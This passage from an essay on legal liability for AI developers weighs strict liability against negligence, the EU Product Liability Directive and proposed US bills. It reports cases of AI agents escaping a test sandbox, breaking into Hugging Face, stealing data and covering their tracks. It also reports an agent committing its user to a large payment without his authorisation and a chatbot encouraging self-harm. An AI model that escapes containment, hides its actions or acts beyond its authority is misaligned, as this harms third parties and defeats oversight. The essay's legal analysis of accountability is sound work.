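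The clinical trial figures also assume that every deployment this risky first causes a smaller accident, which Weil calls a warning shot. If only one in ten did, the jury would have to award $20 billion to have the same effect, and few companies could pay that. Weil thinks punitive damages could work if there were a thousand warning shots for each catastrophe, but probably not if there were only ten. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he concedes that companies might learn to eliminate warning shots without reducing the catastrophic risk much.

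### Deterring too much

Hyperdimensional warns that tort liability could bring the dynamism of the American software industy "to a dramatic halt". Weil replies that strict liability, properly applied, discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. But that is true only if the developer collects the benefits. If a release earns its developer $4 million, carries an expected loss of $5 million and gives its users another $20 million in benefits, society is better off with it, but a strictly liable developer would hold it back. Weil would reward such benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes. That works in principle, but officials would have to know which releases to subsidise, and Weil doubts that they understand frontier AI well enough to write good safety rules.

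The economist Joshua Gans has modelled an AI service used by ordinary customers and by both attackers and defenders of computer systems. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), liability can price out productive users, and compensating victims leads them to defend themselves less. With access to cybersecurity tools held fixed, a monopoly provider should sometimes bear part of the loss but never all of it. In some cases the best amount of liability is zero. This is a good argument against assuming that full liability is always best, but it concerns attacks that the target can resist, and someone injured by a runaway agent may have had no means of defence.

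Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, are a difficult case. The developer cannot recall them or see what people do with them, and it may earn nothing from them. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems, while accepting that open release may increase misuse. The exemption would protect volunteers and researchers but leave victims to bear the losses from that misuse. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold the original developer liable even when someone uses a modified version to do harm. He sees no way to hold it liable if its release helps rivals catch up and a leading company then rushes out something dangerous. For that risk, he suggests regulating open release directly.

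Others would rely less on liability. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) discusses giving companies immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure, and compensating victims quickly through no-fault schemes. But a no-fault scheme gives companies little reason to reduce the danger they create unless their payments into it depend on that danger.

### Dynamite and reservoirs

Porcaro argues that advanced AI is ultrahazardous, like blasting with dynamite or handling nuclear waste. People who do those things are strictly liable because a serious danger remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. He thinks advanced AI meets this test because its developers say that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that safeguards will remain imperfect. His main example is an OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models) and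 several other services while being tested with few safeguards.

Deven Desai, a professor of business law, makes a similar argument in *‘Strict liability’: The legal standard that could help rein in AI*, a November 2026 essay for The Conversation. He cites *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1868 English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. The court held that anyone who keeps something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" does so at his own peril. A model that gets out of its sandbox, an isolated space for running software safely, is a fairly close parallel.

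Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally applied the ultrahazardous category to activities that threaten physical harm, and data theft does not fit that description. Desai adds that the activity must not be in common usage. He thinks lawyers could overcome this obstacle for rogue AI that most people have no access to, but everyday chatbots would be much harder to fit in. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) objects more broadly to scholars who want to judge all AI harms by the standard for dynamite users and lion tamers. The ultrahazardous argument suits the testing and running of powerful agents much better than it suits AI as a whole.

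### The builder and the developer

Hammurabi's laws assume one builder per house. By contrast, *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) lists data collectors, annotators, developers of training software, makers of the finished product and users among those who may contribute to an AI system. Users complicate matters most, because AI systems, unlike houses, act on instructions. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, and without his authorisation, the agent agreed on his behalf to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship.

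Among defenders of strict liability, Porcaro suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable, so that a victim could recover the full amount from either. Trout would put all the liability on the developer, which can usually prevent the harm most cheaply. Users can do less to prevent harm as systems become more autonomous.

Yao thinks courts should read the log of the interaction to find where the system departed from its permitted task, and that it is a mistake to pick one responsible party in advance. If the user controlled each step, the ordinary rules on defective tools would apply. If the user and the system planned the task together, courts could borrow from the law on contractors and professional advice. If the system departed from the task on its own, as a companion chatbot might when it starts to encourage self-harm, Yao would apply strict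 product liability and the rules on employees who stray from their work. Yao's approach therefore leaves room for strict liability. A practical weakness is that the defendant will often be the party that kept the log.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) extends the problem to criminal law. He imagines an agent that hires people online who unknowingly carry out parts of a crime, which may leave it unclear whether anyone is responsible. He proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge, and strict liability offences for developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk. Prison could at least deter someone who has no money to pay damages. But *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should* objects that so many actors are involved in each AI system that punishing one of them without proof of fault would be unreasonable. At worst,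 the penalty would fall on someone who had done nothing wrong, like the builder's son under law 230.

It is also much easier to tell whether a house is sound than whether an AI model is safe. In 2024, Anthropic told California lawmakers that best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research". Weil argues that this supports strict liability, because following best practice may not be enough to keep anyone safe. But on the best reading of law 229, the builder was liable only if his work was unsound, whereas under Weil's ultrahazardous rule a developer could be liable for a model with no identifiable defect. Ordinary product liability is a closer modern match for law 229.

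When a building collapses, investigators can usually find the cause in the rubble. The cause of an AI system's failure can be harder to find. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that AI systems often learn statistical patterns rather than causes, behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions, and may go on learning in use. Even an expert with the developer's full cooperation could struggle to show what went wrong. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim still has to show that the system caused the harm. Someone may also have modified the system since its release, much as a homeowner might knock out a supporting wall. One proposed solution is to shift the burden of proof to the defendant, but the victim first has to know whom to sue. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible.

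The builder laws cover only losses within the customer's household. AI can also harm strangers, which strengthens the case for strict liability. A householder could choose his builder and watch him work, but a company whose servers an AI agent breaks into made no such choice and may get no benefit from the model. Trout relies here on the legal theorist George Fletcher's principle that people should be strictly liable when they expose others to far more risk than they face from them in return.

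### The goring ox

The ox is a closer ancient model for an AI agent than the house, because it acts on its own. Under Hammurabi's laws, an ox's owner paid for a death only if he had ignored an official warning. This rule can be applied without defining a sound ox, and it puts responsibility on the person who controls the animal. For AI, the warning could come from an earlier accident or from the company itself. Desai notes that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it described at length the extraordinary risks its models could pose.

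However, the ox rule is closer to negligence than to strict liability, and excusing the first death makes little sense for a technology whose first serious accident could be its worst. A developer also decides how to train its model and often runs it, whereas an ox's owner doesn't design the animal.

Under the common law, the owner of a dog or an ox is generally strictly liable only if he knew it was dangerous, but the keeper of a tiger has to pay even for its first bite. Weil puts frontier AI in the same group as the tiger. This seems right for a powerful new agent whose makers are still finding out what it can do. A chatbot that has been in wide use for years, and whose failings are mostly familiar and minor, is more like the ox. A model could move from the tiger's group to the ox's as people learn how it behaves, but its record would be much weaker evidence of how a more capable successor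 would behave.

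## What liability law now asks of AI developers

European Union law will soon treat AI systems as products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive and includes software in its definition of a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026.

The directive originally applied to products marketed "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 rules continued only for those marketed before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed the gap by changing the directive's wording to "after 8 December 2026".

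AI systems already on sale stay under the 1985 rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to the legal blog Product Law Perspective (2026). Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the 1985 rules cover software.

A directive binds governments, not companies. Each member state has until 9 December to put the rules into its own law, and victims will sue under that law. If a country misses the deadline, its courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company.

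### Defects, updates and proof in Europe

The directive is strict in the same limited sense as law 229, since liability requires a defect but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people could be expected to use the product and how any ability to keep learning affects its safety.

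*EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems and software that runs as an online service among the products the directive covers. However, the directive's preamble excludes information as such. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the developer could argue that the software worked and only the information was bad. The victim would answer that software which produces such advice is itself unsafe. The courts will have to decide where to draw the line between unsafe software and bad information.

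The directive is more lenient than law 229 toward a maker who, like the builder on soft ground, could not have known of the problem. A developer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Proving that the company was unaware of it is not enough. This defence could matter a great deal for AI because researchers are still working out how to find dangerous behaviour before release. Member states may keep existing rules that deny the defence, or deny it for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so.

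Producers can also usually avoid liability for a defect that arose after the product left their control. But a developer that still controls its software remains liable for a bad update, and for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. If another company substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then puts it on the market, that company counts as a manufacturer too. The original developer can avoid liability if it proves that the defect probably arose afterwards.

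Proving a defect in an AI system could be very hard, so the directive helps the victim. Once a claim is plausible, the court can make the developer hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely. A similar rule covers the link between the defect and the harm. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

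Suppose someone asks an AI agent to tidy a laptop and it deletes ten years of family photographs. This looks like an obvious malfunction, so the owner probably won't need an expert to explain what went wrong inside the model. The directive covers the destruction of private data, such as these photographs, but not of data used for professional purposes, such as the owner's business accounts.

Only human beings can claim under the directive for their own injuries and losses. Besides damage to data, it covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, except property used only for work. Unlike the builder laws, it protects passers-by as well as customers. It requires compensation, whereas under the builder laws the builder or his son could be put to death.

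The manufacturer is the main defendant, but the maker of a defective component may also have to pay. If a company builds a tutoring app on another company's model and a defect in the model makes the app unsafe, the victim can seek the full amount from either company. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative. No contract or national law may limit what these companies owe the victim, which rules out a cap like Trout's for these claims. Victims generally have three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. Their right to claim normally expires ten years after the product's launch, whereas the builder laws set no time limit.

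The directive does little for a company harmed by someone else's AI. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, in certain cases, that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful behaviour, and it would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each country's ordinary law.

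### What American courts have decided

In the United States, the best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the chats. She also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component.

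UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as evidence that courts are beginning to apply product liability to AI. The ruling is fairly weak evidence because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Other courts may follow the ruling but don't have to.

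Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). Kurbalija's version of this defence is "the house built itself". But the law does not make developers strictly liable. A victim still has to establish negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability, and the developer can still dispute what caused the harm.

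### What Congress is considering

No federal statute yet sets a general liability rule for AI developers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes lawsuits as one of the main ways to get redress while Congress moves slowly. Several proposals would change what victims have to prove, and although their sponsors all talk about accountability, the proposals differ.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and give victims a federal right to sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Developers could be liable for a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Some of this is close to negligence: Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target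 AI* (2025) quotes a provision that makes developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that some claims would depend on whether a reasonable alternative design was available, so the victim may need to know what else the developer could have built.

The bill would let the federal Attorney General and state attorneys general sue too. A company that deploys someone else's AI could be liable for modifying or misusing it. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that the company could otherwise ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent. The solvency condition would keep the company in the case when the developer can't pay a judgment.

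Senator Hawley pressed for tougher rules at a Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September 2026. He said that AI agents are "a product" and that their makers should be responsible for serious damage if they make them recklessly. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that his planned bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to both.

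He and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced the bill, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) describes its terms in more detail in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face both if they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards.

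"Should have known" is a negligence standard, whereas recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk. The developer test that 葉 describes is therefore easier for prosecutors to meet than the one Hawley announced, and it could send an executive to prison for carelessness. Murphy has said that executives might go to jail, a personal penalty that is closer to law 229 than anything in the European directive. Unlike law 229, the bill would excuse a developer who had taken reasonable precautions.

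Other senators have discussed a duty to take reasonable precautions. Rozen reported in September that negotiators were considering making companies demonstrate that they were taking such precautions (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). This would still be a fault standard, but the company would have to do more of the work of showing what precautions exist.

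Two House proposals address harm to third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from their agents, according to Nicholas Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act goes further and would hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. One such action would be an agent breaking into a stranger's computer against its developer's wishes.

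The SAFE AI Act would also create federal safety standards and let the government block dangerous models. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, it would add civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger protections. Fines don't by themselves compensate victims, so the liability provision matters to them. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

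A 2025 bill in the Rhode Island General Assembly contains the clearest version of strict liability. It would make developers of certain large models liable for injuries to people who were not using the model, "regardless of the degree of care they exercised". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model state bill that applies strict liability only to catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when a few companies control the evidence. The European directive addresses this problem with disclosure rules and legal presumptions, but still requires a defect.

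### The Hugging Face case

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows how much the choice of liability rule matters. According to 葉, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and tried to steal data and cover their tracks. OpenAI had developed the model and was running the test, so there was no customer to share the blame. If Hugging Face sued, its main difficulty would be proving a claim that the law recognises.

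To succeed in negligence, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, took less than reasonable care and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Carelessness may be the easier part to prove, because the test had few safeguards and OpenAI was slow to realise that it was responsible. A court might infer negligence from the escape, as the majority in *Escola* did from the exploding bottle. OpenAI could reply that its precautions were normal for such research, and Hugging Face would need internal records and expert witnesses to challenge that.

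The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle. American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for financial harm when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Much of the cost of an intrusion is purely financial, such as paying investigators, rebuilding systems and losing customers. If Californian law applied, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but it would not require courts to compensate these losses.

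The European directive would not help Hugging Face even if its new rules had applied in July. It does not compensate companies or cover professional property such as Hugging Face's servers and business data. OpenAI could also defend itself by proving that it had never put the model on the market or into service. A private user whose files the agents destroyed could bring a claim, but OpenAI could still use that defence. If the agents only copied the files, the directive would not cover the loss of privacy, though data protection law might.

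American product liability law has a similar difficulty, since section 402A applies to sellers and a company testing an unreleased model has not sold it. It is also unclear what was defective. A model with its safeguards reduced for a test might break into computers because it is good at what the testers wanted to measure, in which case the better candidate for a defect is the sandbox that should have contained it. The AI LEAD Act would partly solve the first problem. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill defines a developer to include someone who builds a system for their own use, and refers to harm to businesses as well as consumers. Hugging Face would still have to establish one of the bill's grounds for liability.

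Under a general strict liability rule, the plaintiff would need to show only that OpenAI's agents had caused a loss the rule covers. Existing American law might impose strict liability if a court accepted Porcaro's argument that testing such agents is ultrahazardous, but the law's traditional focus on physical harm is an obstacle. The SAFE AI draft fits the facts much better because the intrusion was an unintended action against a third party. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe rule would probably not apply to an intrusion on this scale.

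The criminal provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mostly cover intentional or knowing conduct, and OpenAI's staff do not appear to have intended the break-in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate hearing that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws because legislators wrote that standard for human offenders. He pointed to alternatives in state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair and deceptive practices, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, as Roll Call reported. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, prosecutors could instead ask whether OpenAI had reasonable safeguards and should have known what its agents could do.

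Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, likewise warns that existing law may offer no clear answer. In December 2026, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still saw essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. The Hugging Face case shows that a company can suffer an intrusion, know who built and ran the agents, and still have no sure way to get compensation.

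An agent can act through rented servers or stolen accounts, and even strict liability is useless to a victim who cannot find out whose agent it was. The European disclosure rules help only once the victim has a defendant to sue. A proposed American law on emergency shutdowns would require companies to report certain incidents to the government and preserve model weights and activity records, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Congressman Ted Lieu's office. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require systems for tracing agents before serious harm forces courts to improvise.
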